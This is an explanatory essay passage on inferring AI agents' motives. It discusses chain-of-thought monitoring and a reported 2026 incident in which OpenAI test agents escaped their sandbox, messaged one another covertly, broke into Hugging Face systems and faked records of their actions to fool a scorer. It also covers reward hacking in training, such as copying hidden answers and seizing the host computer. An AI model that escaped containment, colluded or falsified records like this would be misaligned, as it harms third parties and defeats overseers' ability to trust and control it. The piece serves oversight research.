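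An explicit statement is better evidence, especially if the model acts on it. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that researchers could soundly use the reasoning of then-current models to tell honest behaviour from deceptive behaviour, but doubted that this would always be true. One reason for doubt is that if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. To judge how far to trust a model's reasoning, an outsider therefore needs to know whether its developers trained it to reason in an acceptable way.

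### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents in the test, which were models working on their own with computer tools, escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judge that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the program that would score them, more than stealing answers.

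Each agent had to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw. In many tasks this was impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, some agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. OpenAI's version did not check how a flag was obtained, so these agents could have submitted the computed flags and received full marks. They held back because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check.

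This is the strongest evidence for METR's judgement. An agent that wants a passing score and already has the flag has little reason to steal it. If it also believes that the scorer will reject the flag, it has a reason to find out how the scorer works and how to fool it. The attack makes sense as a way to get a passing score only if the agents held this false belief. Their messages and their long efforts to fake records of their own actions are good evidence that they did.

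Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and list the reasons each one expressed. An agent could express several.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
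| Exploring because there was an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so these figures alone would not support METR's judgement. When the AI model classified each agent by its main reason, that reason was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Even this division is uncertain, because an agent might want records of other attempts for what they revealed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

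In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) presents the break-in as an effort to cover up cheating. This is closer to METR's view than it sounds, since many agents did want to hide how they had obtained their flags, though they seem to have wanted to hide it from the scorer. Both METR and OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

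OpenAI's description suits an agent that still hoped to find a genuine solution, and METR's suits one that had given up on finding any. Most of the agents were probably closer to giving up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is the kind of comparison Grünbaum asked for, and it strongly suggests that agents turned to the message board because they were failing, but it doesn't show what they were looking for there.

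Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts at a good score but might teach the others something about the scorer. One reasoned that sacrificing its own prospects was rational because they were already close to nothing. Another planned a risky experiment but called it off after estimating that it was more likely to spoil the agent's own result than to help. Looking for one purpose behind all 700 would be a mistake, as it was with the groups quarrelling over homelessness in San Francisco.

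A controlled change to the situation could have separated the motives better. METR's account predicts that new agents who had computed a flag would have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone if they were convinced that the scorer checked only the flag. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI later ran a different comparison and found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they have ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. As with shutdown, this shows that the situation strongly affects what agents do, but it doesn't show what these agents wanted.

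The main evidence was the agents' written reasoning, recorded in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, though those Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials of the technique.

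Summerfield's warning about anecdotes therefore applies to many of the quotations in METR's account, but less to the finding that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, which is based on many transcripts. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's report is harder to check on this point. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that the report quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning.

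### What OpenAI found in its training records

METR's investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave like this, and OpenAI removed some of what Wijk and colleagues had written about the main model's training. OpenAI had the records, and its report is much more informative about the behaviour's origin than about the motive.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It found a way to get at the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a certain time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Agents also began leaving messages for one another during training, which OpenAI thinks grew out of their practice with an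 official tool for working together.

These records make the attack much less surprising, but they don't show whether the agents aimed to satisfy the scorer or to get the solutions. In the first task, copying the answer and satisfying the scorer were the same act, so a reward for it would have encouraged either aim, just as the warehouse robot's rewards didn't distinguish red parcels from urgent ones. The records also suggest that probing may have become partly a habit, something the agents did whenever the expected tools failed. To find out, an investigator could adapt Dickinson's test with the rat by telling agents that they had already passed and seeing whether they kept probing.

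Knowing about the training does help to interpret at least one thing the agents did. They worked hard to fake the records of their actions but did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues point out that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. They add that the agents could also have got this idea from the paper about the test. Someone who knew nothing of the training might instead think the agents were not seriously trying to deceive the scorer.

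METR wants outside investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
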